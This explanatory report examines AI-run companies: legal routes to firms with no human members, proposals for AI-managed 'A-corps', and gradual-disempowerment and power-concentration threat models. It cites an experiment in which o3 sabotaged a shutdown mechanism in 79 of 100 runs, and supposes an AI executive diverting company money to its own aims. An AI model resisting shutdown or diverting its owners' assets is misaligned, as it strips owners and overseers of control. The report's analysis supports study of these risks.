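Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to stop the company from putting money ahead of its stated purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangement to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Four of the five seats are filled, and the trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety in particular.

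Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could in principle dismiss Amodei, just as OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss its chief executive in 2023. But OpenAI's directors couldn't run the company without its staff. If AI agents could keep Anthropic running through a walkout, its directors and founders would both have less to fear from one. Whoever controlled the agents and the computers they run on would then have a large advantage in any dispute.

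Anthropic's employees have one formal power that OpenAI's staff lacked. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Employees would still have this vote even if threatening to leave stopped working. But managers decide whom to hire and keep, so if Anthropic came to need far fewer people, managers would choose most of those who could vote with the founders against the trust.

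## Companies with no people, as proposed and in law

If Anthropic came to need far fewer people, its remaining staff could still refuse to do something or vote against it. In a fully automated firm, machines would do all the work, including management, so there would be no staff to do either. The firm's goals would depend on its owners, its directors (if it had any) and the AI that ran it. Two writers have described how such a firm might work or come about, and lawyers have argued since 2014 over whether the law already allows one.

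### Patel's firm of copies

*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) assumes that AI can do almost anything a person can. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. Patel argues that people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and overlook the advantages AIs will have because they are software.

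The first of these is copying. A company today spends years finding and training a great engineer. If that engineer were software, the company could run a million copies, or copy a team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. It could copy managers too. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't supervise all the company's staff himself, but copies of an AI version of him could replace its 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its code and handle every negotiation.

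The copies could also merge what they learn. Patel describes a central AI executive, "mega-Sundar", that would send out specialised copies of itself and absorb their experience when they finished. People can take years to teach each other what they know, but Patel expects the copies to communicate in the numerical form that AI models use internally, with almost no misunderstandings.

Copying would make ordinary work cheap, so a company would spend most of its money on the few decisions that benefit from more thought. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI executive, about as much as Google's parent company made in profit in 2024. Before buying a rival, the executive might simulate three years of market changes and compare 1,000 alternatives.

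Finally, successful firms could be copied. Patel, following the writer Gwern Branwen, says companies can't copy themselves because their culture and skill are in their people. But an automated firm could start a duplicate in another industry, and the most profitable duplicates would become the templates for more. Patel doesn't conclude that one firm would take over the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans still need the outside test of profits and losses, and a very large firm can drift away from what its customers want.

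Companies already run many copies of the same model, so that part of the essay requires little speculation. Merging is more speculative, since today's agents mostly share what they learn by writing it down for each other.

### Cotton-Barratt's slower route

*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes a similar kind of company emerging much more gradually. Cotton-Barratt offers the history as one possibility, not as a prediction.

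In this history, workers in the late 2020s consult AI more and more, and companies collect data on exactly what they want from each task. Managers then reorganise workflows to suit automation. By the early to mid-2030s, AI is advising companies on what to automate next. People watch these systems closely at first, but much of that supervision soon proves automatable too. The first companies with no human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Over the next few years, many ordinary companies lose nearly all their human managers but keep some human workers. Cheap robots start to replace those workers in the late 2030s.

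In Cotton-Barratt's version of 2041, most countries still require human directors, but the directors increasingly let AI do much or all of their work. People hand over control without anyone having to decide that they should, unlike in Patel's firm, which has one AI in charge by design. After scandals in 2036, the US and the EU make suppliers of AI services liable if those services help a company break the law.

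Some of this already looks out of date. Cotton-Barratt's companies use specialised systems for brief tasks, and general-purpose agents are a wrong guess in the history, but companies such as ClickUp now use thousands of agents. Andon Labs has also reversed the order of automation by having AI manage a café where people still make the coffee. But that café was losing money, so the description of early automated companies as gimmicks still looks fairly accurate.

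### Do copies remove conflict inside the firm?

Patel claims that an automated firm would have no principal-agent problem between managers and staff, because copies of the chief executive would share the chief executive's goals and judgment. Human employees want promotions, shorter hours or a bigger department, and may lack the judgment to act as the chief executive would.

Copies of one model don't necessarily pursue one aim, though. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The two might cooperate, or compete for the same budget. A firm that told one copy to increase sales and another to reduce complaints could have the same problem. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of identical agents did worse than a single agent, partly because each left problems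 for the others to handle. Identical training didn't prevent this, but Patel's more capable, merged copies might avoid it.

Copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers check every plan, and each misses 20% of serious faults. If they miss faults independently, only 0.8% get past all three. If the reviewers are copies, and half of the faults each one misses are invisible to every copy, about 10% get through. Adding another hundred copies wouldn't reduce that below 10%. Merging could make this worse, because a false lesson one copy learned could reach all the others. The danger extends beyond a single firm in Cotton-Barratt's history, where most companies in some countries come to depend on the same management software.

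The firm would also lose the employees who might object to its aims. Google's employees opposed Project Maven because they cared about more than Google's profits. Economists would call that a conflict between the company and its staff, and Patel argues that ending such conflicts makes a firm more efficient. That benefits whoever sets the firm's goals, but whether it benefits anyone else depends on what those goals are.

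A company could have a different developer's model review its plans, or train a reviewer to look for reasons to reject them. Either should reduce shared errors, but would also bring back some of the disagreement that copying was meant to remove. A reviewer that judges plans differently from the executive will sometimes block good ones, and the company then has to decide which of the two to trust.

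### The wider gap between the executive and the owners

Patel concedes that a different principal-agent problem would get worse. The AI executive and its copies would know everything about the company, while outside shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". For example, only the executive could judge whether the $100 billion computing budget for its own thinking was worthwhile, and shareholders would have to take its word or find some way to check.

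Auditors could check some things more easily in an automated firm than they can in companies today. The firm can record everything it does, and an auditor could rerun one of the executive's past decisions with one fact changed to see whether the answer changes. But if the copies communicate in numbers that people can't read, auditors would need a reliable translation to use the company's most complete record. Auditors also mainly establish whether the accounts are accurate, and accounts can be accurate even when the company spends money on something its owners would reject.

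Owners could hire AI advisers of their own. Most shareholders now have little reason to study a company closely. If better oversight would add $1 billion to a company's value and cost $1 million, someone who owns 0.01% of the shares would gain $100,000 and so wouldn't pay for it alone. If AI cut the cost to $10,000, the same shareholder would profit from paying for it alone. This could make shareholders much more active.

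However, the adviser can only analyse what the company discloses, and the company's executive would have far more computing power to prepare those disclosures. If both used the same model, the adviser might also overlook the problems that the executive overlooked. The adviser, like the executive, is an agent acting for the owner, so the owner has to know whether to trust it.

The owners' last resort is to replace the executive or shut the company down. This power is useful even to owners who understand very little, because an executive that depends on their approval has a reason to keep them satisfied. The more the owners would lose by using it, the weaker it is. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and replacing its AI executive would destroy $30 billion because the executive holds so much of the company's knowledge. Owners who care only about money would put up with an executive that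 diverted $20 billion to its own aims. Owners could reduce this dependence by keeping a rival model ready to take over. An earlier version of the same executive would be a poorer substitute, since it might have the same aims.

Owners also need the shutdown to work. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model. The result is a good reason to put the off switch where the AI can't reach it, though it doesn't show that a company's AI would resist its owners. Many shareholders couldn't order a shutdown in any case. Anthropic's public investors, for example, can't outvote its founders when most of the founders agree.

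### Rules that directors be human

Corporate law seems to rule out a company with no people. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires each director of a corporation to be a "natural person", meaning a human. The UK's Companies Act 2006 lets one company act as a director of another but requires at least one human director. Since November 2025, new directors in the UK have also had to verify their identity.

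A corporation can avoid Delaware's rule because, under the same statute, a board manages every corporation unless its founding document provides otherwise. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) reports a test of this exception. LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document stated that it would have no board and that another company, BA 230 LLC, would manage it. Delaware granted the charter. A state office's acceptance of the paperwork is weaker evidence than a court ruling would be, but the wording of the statute supports LoPucki's reading.

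A limited liability company (LLC) doesn't need a board. Its owners, called members, can arrange almost everything in a private contract, the operating agreement. A member can be another company, so there can be several layers of LLCs between a company and its human owners, and some lawyers think an LLC doesn't need a human owner at any layer.

### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first set out how this might work in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, reduces the method to four steps:

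1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program's hardware, and any intellectual property in it, to the company.
4. The founder leaves, so that the company has no members.

The program would still not be a person in law, but in practice it could own a house or sign a contract, because the company could. This depends on the second step. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 paper by Bayern and several colleagues, argues that a company's agreement can adopt the output of any system as the company's own act. If an agreement can commit a company to buy when the price falls below $10, it can also commit it to buy whenever a program decides to.

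The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a founder can make such a contract as precise as necessary.

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, because of statutory definitions such as New York's, which describes an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". He also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern answers that a definition doesn't override a statute's working rules, and that several states let people form an LLC before it has any members. A model law that several states have adopted allows 90 days without members before an LLC must begin to dissolve, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change.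 Even if an LLC does have to dissolve, dissolution only starts the process of settling its affairs, which can take years.

LoPucki also considers Bayern's reading of these statutes questionable. It isn't clear that rules letting a company wait 90 days for its first or next member were meant to let it operate without one permanently. But Bayern has a second method that avoids this problem, and LoPucki accepts that it works. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has the one member the law requires, but no person owns either.

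A third method keeps human members but makes them powerless. In a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members of a company in which any new decision needs 990 votes. Twenty of them agree in advance to vote against everything. At most 980 members can then vote in favour, so no new decision can pass and the program stays in charge. He asks whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

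That question is a problem for any law that merely requires a company to have human owners. It also suggests that a better law would require some identifiable group of people to be able to change the program's instructions without needing a majority they could never reach. An ordinary LLC with one human member passes this test, because that person can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time.

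Bayern also doubts that courts would undo such a company once it had been trading. If a robot's company bought a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discovered that a robot controlled the owner only after the house had risen in value to $390,000, it's hard to see what they would have lost or who should get the house. The argument is weaker for a company that owes money. An unpaid supplier or an injured customer would have an obvious claim, and a judge would want to know whether any person was hiding behind the program.

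Bayern's methods remove people from a company's internal decisions, but the state could still regulate, sue or dissolve the company.

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company that an algorithm controls with no human participation. LoPucki thinks outside control of such companies would fail, and warns that they would do best in crime. Bayern had argued that they add little danger, because software can already do the same things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki gives three reasons why removing that person matters. First, even a very immoral person usually has limits. Second, the police can threaten a person with prison, and friends or relatives can apply pressure. Third, software can copy itself into a new company within hours, whereas a criminal has to recruit someone.

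Copying would also protect a company against new laws. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities. A company with a copy in each would keep one copy on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65%.

Governments have a financial reason to leave such gaps open. Companies can register in one place and do business in another, and the law where they register usually governs their internal affairs. States therefore compete to attract registrations, which provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. LoPucki concludes that companies will always find a government willing to sell them the rules they want. Bayern agrees that one permissive jurisdiction is probably enough to make companies with no people possible, but finds this much less alarming.

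Officials may not even know which companies to look for. LoPucki describes how the political scientist Jason Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation whose records didn't contain his name. One of the five largest US banks then opened an account for it after seeing a scan of his driving licence with an old address on it. In 2021 Congress required companies to disclose their real owners, which LoPucki had doubted it would do, but since March 2025 the US Treasury has exempted companies formed in the United States.

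LoPucki was too confident about what software could do in 2018. The article reports that most commentators believed algorithms of the time could run profitable businesses, but leading AI models still lost money in all 15 of Andon Labs' businesses in December 2026. A company that can't pay for its own computing needs a person to keep funding it, and the police can look for that person. However, crime may be easier than legitimate business because a fraudster doesn't have to deliver anything. LoPucki's warning will become more serious if agents become able to support themselves.

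### A-corps

Unlike LoPucki, who would ban algorithms from controlling companies, Arbel and colleagues want to create a new kind of company for AI to run, which they call an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. They start from the premise that nobody can hold an AI agent responsible without knowing which agent acted. One request might involve 17 copies of Claude, several other companies' models and some small agents that vanish minutes later.

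An A-corp would have human owners, identified in a registry, and an AI manager. The manager would hold a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions. One agent might be allowed to read the company's network settings, for example, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier could check a permission against the registry in a fraction of a second. The A-corp could own property, sign contracts and pay damages. An agent's action would legally be the company's if, and only if, the agent had a valid permission for it.

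This would solve what Arbel and colleagues call the "thin" identity problem of connecting an AI's actions to a human. The "thick" problem is to identify groups of AI agents that share goals, so that a penalty falls on the ones that caused the harm. They expect A-corps to solve this second problem themselves. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so a manager would be careful about which agents it trusted with the company's assets. If it chose badly, it would lose those assets and its company would fail.

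The proposal conflicts with LoPucki's article less than it seems to. LoPucki argues that an algorithm can't be deterred from its goals, but accepts that it might be deterred from a particular way of pursuing them. Arbel and colleagues' proposal needs only the second kind of deterrence. If fraud would cost an A-corp money that its manager needs for other plans, the manager has a reason to avoid fraud even if it doesn't care about the law.

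The strength of that reason depends on how much money the company has. Suppose an A-corp has $1,000, and one of its plans has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the A-corp's expected loss is only $100, because it can't pay more than it has. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which normally protects owners from having to pay the rest. They point out that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and say they would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed. Compulsory insurance would also help, since an insurer that had to cover the damage would want to inspect the plan first.

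Arbel and colleagues don't think enough companies would adopt the system by choice. Someone hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would rather not know who is on the other side of a transaction. They therefore want the law eventually to require A-corps for AI agents that deal with the public. Because companies might register wherever the rules are weakest, they would make registration a condition of access to American customers and computing power. Laws in Wyoming and Tennessee offer a partial model. They recognise organisations that members run through blockchain software, but these often hide their members' identities, while A-corps would disclose their owners.

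The proposal is weakest on who decides the company's goals. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to generally match those of its senior AI managers. They acknowledge that an owner who disliked those goals might withdraw the company's money and close it, but add that an owner might instead let a successful AI manager spend some of the company's assets on the manager's own aims, as a kind of salary. The law could then identify, tax and punish the company, but its human owner might still have little influence over what it did from day to day.

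An owner could have more control if the registry let people cancel the AI manager's key immediately. Selling shares or going to court takes longer, and the manager could empty a bank account in the meantime.

Arbel and colleagues also consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as machines replace people. They reply that AI will produce a large share of economic income with or without A-corps, and that governments could tax these companies and redistribute the money. They add that people would keep their votes and could ban AI from critical industries. This is a reasonable answer if voters and governments stay independent of the companies they are supposed to control.

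### What a human signature is worth

If lawmakers require a person to approve a company's main decisions, that person may still control very little. Some people already make a living as nominee directors, who serve on boards and do as they are told. LoPucki quotes a standard contract under which the director acts "only under the express written instructions" of the shareholder. Such contracts are common, even though the law in almost every country requires directors to use their own judgment in the company's interests. The busiest nominees have each held more than 4,000 directorships. Someone with 4,000 directorships who worked 2,000 hours a year would have half an hour a year for each company.

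An AI could hire such a director as easily as a person could. To cover whoever is really in charge, UK law recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. But software isn't legally a person, so an AI that a board always obeyed would apparently fall outside the definition, unless a court treated the company or individual behind it as the shadow director. A German rule may suit AI better. Shareholders who knowingly let someone ineligible to be a director run a company can be liable for the resulting damage. A similar rule for software would give owners a reason to make sure a capable human was in charge.

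Conscientious directors could lose control too, as they do in Cotton-Barratt's history. Suppose an AI executive sends a board 200 decisions a month and each director has 20 hours to review them. Each director then has six minutes per decision, and all the information comes from the AI under review. If the board had to approve only the ten most important decisions, each director would have two hours per decision. A law that requires fewer approvals could therefore preserve more control, provided that people, not the AI, choose which decisions need approval. Those decisions should include the choice of model and any change to the executive's goals or to what it may do without approval.

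A company could also test whether its directors check what they sign by having an outside auditor occasionally slip in a seriously flawed proposal. How often the board caught these would be better evidence of scrutiny than its number of approvals, because nobody could tell from the minutes whether a board that approved everything had an excellent executive or had stopped reading.

A director's signature is useful even when the director has little control, because it gives victims someone to sue and prosecutors someone to question. But holding the director responsible can be unfair if they had no realistic chance of spotting the problem, and it won't improve decisions they can't understand. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and chosen experts. If courts extended that protection to advice from an AI executive, a director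 who signed without checking would risk very little.

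## What happens to human control when every competitor automates

The owners of an automated company can replace its AI executive or shut the company down, if they are willing to bear the cost. When rivals are automated too, that cost includes the business lost to them in the meantime. Several researchers argue that this kind of competition could make people lose control of the economy, even if nobody intends it and every machine does what its owner wants.

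### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells the story of a "production web", a network of automated companies that ends up needing nothing from people. The story begins with software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them and even settle conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry because companies without it fall behind.

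The most automated companies then start to trade mainly with each other, because they can close deals faster than companies that have to wait for a person. Builders, utilities, property firms and suppliers of materials join up with robotic factories that can make almost anything. One company in the network develops software that does engineers' work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

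At first people do well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so the companies switch to their own digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts can't help much, because in competition cases they look for harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and humanity dies out.

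Critch retells the story with different details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to keep one member away. Similarly, making one company's AI safe, or closing one company, would change little while competition still rewards the others for automating.

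A company may be unable to slow down alone. Suppose two rivals have people approve every large deal, and each earns $10 million a year. If one drops the approvals, it wins business by answering faster and earns $14 million, while the other falls to $4 million. If both drop them, neither is faster and more mistakes get through, so each earns $8 million. Each company earns more by dropping the approvals whatever its rival does, so both end up with $8 million instead of $10 million. A law requiring approvals at both companies would make both richer.

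The trap exists only if dropping approvals raises profits, though. If unapproved deals went wrong so often that the faster company earned only $9 million, it would keep its approvals. Whole companies are roughly in that position today, since all 15 businesses that Andon Labs' agents ran in December 2026 lost money. For single tasks such as writing code, machines already have the advantage.

The end of this scenario is less plausible than the beginning, because owners, customers and governments would all have to fail for years to redirect the companies, even as the damage became steadily more obvious.

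### The premises of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to explain how that failure could happen. They apply the argument to culture and governments as well as the economy. The economic part rests on five claims:

1. The economy gives people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that it will. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. Most economic activity therefore consists of people making things for other people.
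2. People influence the economy partly on purpose, by striking, boycotting a company or choosing an employer. They influence it far more without trying, because companies need workers to produce anything and customers to buy it.
3. AI could replace people in almost all of their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move to more complex ones.
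4. Companies will make that replacement even where many people would rather they didn't.
5. People then lose influence over the economy, and governments and culture don't restore it, because the same pressures weaken people's hold on those too.

Four pressures support the claim that companies will replace people:

- Competition favours companies that let AI choose investments and suppliers over companies that insist on close human oversight.
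- AI is easy to copy, while each new employee needs years of training.
- Regulation has gaps. An American employer owes 7.65% in payroll tax on an ordinary salary, or $3,825 on $50,000, and owes nothing of the kind on software. A company could therefore save money by switching to an AI that costs exactly as much as the worker.
- People invest less in skills that they expect machines to take over. Companies train fewer beginners and students choose other subjects, so a few years later there are fewer capable people and a stronger case for using AI. The falling share of juniors among Anthropic's technical hires may be an early example.

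People can lose control even when every AI follows its instructions. Suppose a supermarket tells its purchasing agent to find the cheapest reliable supplier, and the agent picks an automated farm. The farm's owner tells another agent to buy land wherever it earns most. A power company tells a third to sell to the highest bidder, which is a data centre. All three agents do as they're told, and all three owners gain. The people who live nearby lose their jobs, and their land and electricity become more expensive, although nobody chose that result. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its owner's intentions isn't enough to prevent such outcomes.

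### Losing influence and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

Suppose people do $70 of every $100 of spending, and automated companies do the rest by buying from each other. If people's spending grows by 2% a year and the companies' by 10%, after 25 years the figures look like this:

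| | Now | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| People's spending | $70 | $115 |
| Spending between automated companies | $30 | $325 |
| People's share | 70% | 26% |

Few people would feel that anything had gone wrong, because they can buy 64% more than before. But most of a company's potential customers would now be machines.

Relative loss can turn into absolute loss if both groups want the same scarce things, such as land, energy and raw materials. If bidding by automated companies doubled the price of everything people buy, the same $115 would buy 18% less than the original $70 did. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, points to the role of biofuel demand in recent famines.

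Kulveit and colleagues count even the milder outcome as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources. That isn't obviously right, because Britain's people are much richer than they were in 1870, even though the country produces a far smaller share of the world's output. But Britain kept a government and laws that could protect what its people owned, and a smaller share is most dangerous when people also lose the ability to protect what they have left.

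### Companies that reinvest everything

Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, had reached a similar conclusion by treating companies a little like species. He imagines very advanced AI in a lightly regulated market and asks which companies would grow fastest. Growth depends heavily on the earnings a company keeps, which he writes for all companies together as

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is what the companies produce, wL is the wages they pay for labour L, and K is their capital. Households receive dividends and interest on that capital at rate i, δ is wear and tear, and g is taxes minus subsidies. Everything that households and governments receive is subtracted, so competition should favour companies that pay them less, whatever the managers want.

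Suppose two companies start with $100 million each and earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays half of its earnings to its owners, so it grows by 5% a year. The other reinvests everything and grows by 10%.

| Year | Pays out half | Reinvests everything | Reinvesting company's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 50% |
| 10 | $163 million | $259 million | 61% |
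| 25 | $339 million | $1.08 billion | 76% |
| 50 | $1.15 billion | $11.7 billion | 91% |

The second company isn't any better at making things. It comes to dominate only because it gives nothing away.

In practice, a company that reinvests everything eventually runs out of projects that earn 10%. Reinvestment also doesn't have to make owners poorer. Amazon paid no dividend in its first two decades on the stock market, and its shareholders did very well because they could sell their shares. Owners lose only if they can never take money out. Pueyo expects this to happen because he thinks companies without effective owners, or owned by other companies, would outgrow companies that pay households. Shawn Bayern's arrangement, in which two companies own each other, would be a legal form for such companies.

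By this argument, senior managers and investors are no safer than anyone else, since a company that supports them carries a cost its rivals don't. Pueyo finds some hope in this, because it gives powerful people a selfish reason to change the system. He proposes an economy that no longer pursues growth, a much bigger change than most people worried about AI would ask for.

### Owners with obedient machines

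A natural reply is that even if AI replaces workers, people can still have influence through what they own. An automated company whose AI reliably serves its shareholders could trade in the production web as fast as any other and pay them the profits. It is then hard to see at what point people would lose control.

How well human control holds up under competition depends on how much it slows a company down. Suppose a company and its rival start at the same size, and the rival grows 10% a year without checking its AI. If the company's owners spend time checking theirs, and this reduces its growth to 9%, it will still make up 39% of the two companies' combined size after 50 years, so it can survive the handicap. If checking halves its growth to 5%, its share will be 9%. And in a market where the fastest bidder wins every contract, even a short delay for approval could lose a company all its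 business.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight would work, however much was spent on it, because AI will do too much, too quickly, for people to follow. They also cite the writer Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes fast. England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. However, many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations afterwards, so the example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

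Property rights also protect only people who own property. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5% of household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve. If wages disappeared, they would have very little, even with secure property rights, unless someone redistributed the profits.

### Why the need for customers may not help

Companies' need for customers gives a country a good reason to keep people's incomes up, but it gives a single company almost no reason to keep its own workers. Suppose 1,000 equal companies each pay $10 million in wages, and their workers spend all of it evenly across the 1,000. If one company replaces its staff with machines that cost $4 million, it saves $6 million and loses only about $10,000 in sales, because its former workers did nearly all their shopping elsewhere. If every company does the same, each loses $10 million in sales, unless someone else,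 such as the machines' owners, spends the money instead.

Pueyo goes further and argues that the economy does not need human customers. In his scenario, the only remaining demand comes from companies buying from each other in order to grow. He admits that this would serve no purpose, but thinks competition could produce it anyway. Such an economy could continue only if nobody who controlled the companies wanted to take the money out and spend it, so the objection about customers depends on whether owners keep control.

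### Taxes, rules and who pays for the state

Governments could tax automated companies, distribute the revenue and require that humans, not AI, make certain decisions. People who expect this to work reject the claim that other institutions will fail to restore human influence. Arbel and colleagues make much the same argument in defending companies run by AI.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend several such measures, including higher taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI may own. But they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it or have it repealed, and countries that refuse to adopt it may grow faster.

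Kulveit and colleagues also think redistribution could weaken democracy. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it taxed AI companies instead and paid its citizens an income, it would no longer need them in the same way, and it could threaten to stop paying. The paper compares this to states that depend on oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their people.

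Norway is an important exception. It receives a great deal of oil money and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. That suggests governments should put the rules and the payments in place while they still depend on workers' taxes. OpenAI seems to expect a large change. *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the company's April 2026 policy paper argued that minor adjustments won't be enough if superintelligence affects jobs, taxes and public systems at the same time.

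Governments would also need to know how far the process had gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Company accounts don't normally include either figure, but a regulator could require companies to report both without restricting what they do.

### Doubts that machines can replace everyone

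Other critics reject an earlier step in the argument, the claim that AI could do nearly all of people's work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that even human-level AI would not make a "truly post-human bureaucracy" possible. If they are right, companies would still depend on some people, who would keep some influence. How much would depend on how many of them there were and how easily managers could replace them.

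Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks people in the AI industry have overestimated the speed of change. In an October 2026 lecture, he said that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher joblessness than there is. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also reports his concession that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

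The surveys and payroll records support Ball's view of the past, but most of that data predates capable agents. Ball's concession also suggests watching for a company with no staff that takes customers from well-run human rivals year after year. Such a company would be far stronger evidence for the production web than any number of layoffs.

### Power in the hands of a few

Many people who worry about AI and power expect a different result, in which a small group gains control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes power concentration among the risks that can arise without any AI behaving badly. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors list the concentration of AI power in countries and companies among their reasons for delaying superintelligence, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Before joining OpenAI, Ball told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he worried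 about "power imbalances" if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI loyal to one person could replace the supporters that an illegal seizure of power would otherwise need. Anthropic's "many hands" principle for Claude is meant to reduce this danger.

This view accepts that most people could lose their influence, but denies that machines or market forces would gain it. Today's companies fit this view better. Jack Dorsey could decide to cut 4,000 jobs at Block, and Anthropic's seven founders can outvote all of its public shareholders when most of the founders agree. These people could still change their companies' goals, and automation has mostly given them more power over how their companies work.

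One danger could also follow the other. A few executives might gain control and then come to rely on AI for everything they know about their companies, as ClickUp's chief executive has begun to do. If Pueyo is right, companies that stopped supporting such executives would eventually outgrow those that didn't.

The remedies can conflict. If five AI companies agreed among themselves to automate more slowly, they would reduce the pressure to drop human approvals, but the five people in charge would gain a great deal of influence over the economy. Splitting the five companies into 50 would spread that power more widely but give each company a stronger reason to drop human approvals. A law that applied the same limits to every company, and that the companies didn't write, would avoid both problems.

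### The November 2026 dispute

In late November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They start from cases such as self-driving cars, reasoning that if a machine demonstrably makes fewer fatal mistakes than people, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths.

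Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want AI to make the decisions that lives and safety depend on. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward in people. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

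Other leaders took the opposite side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay OpenAI had published a week earlier, Ball (2026) says he despises the industry's largely unspoken belief that AI will inevitably take over the running of companies and governments.

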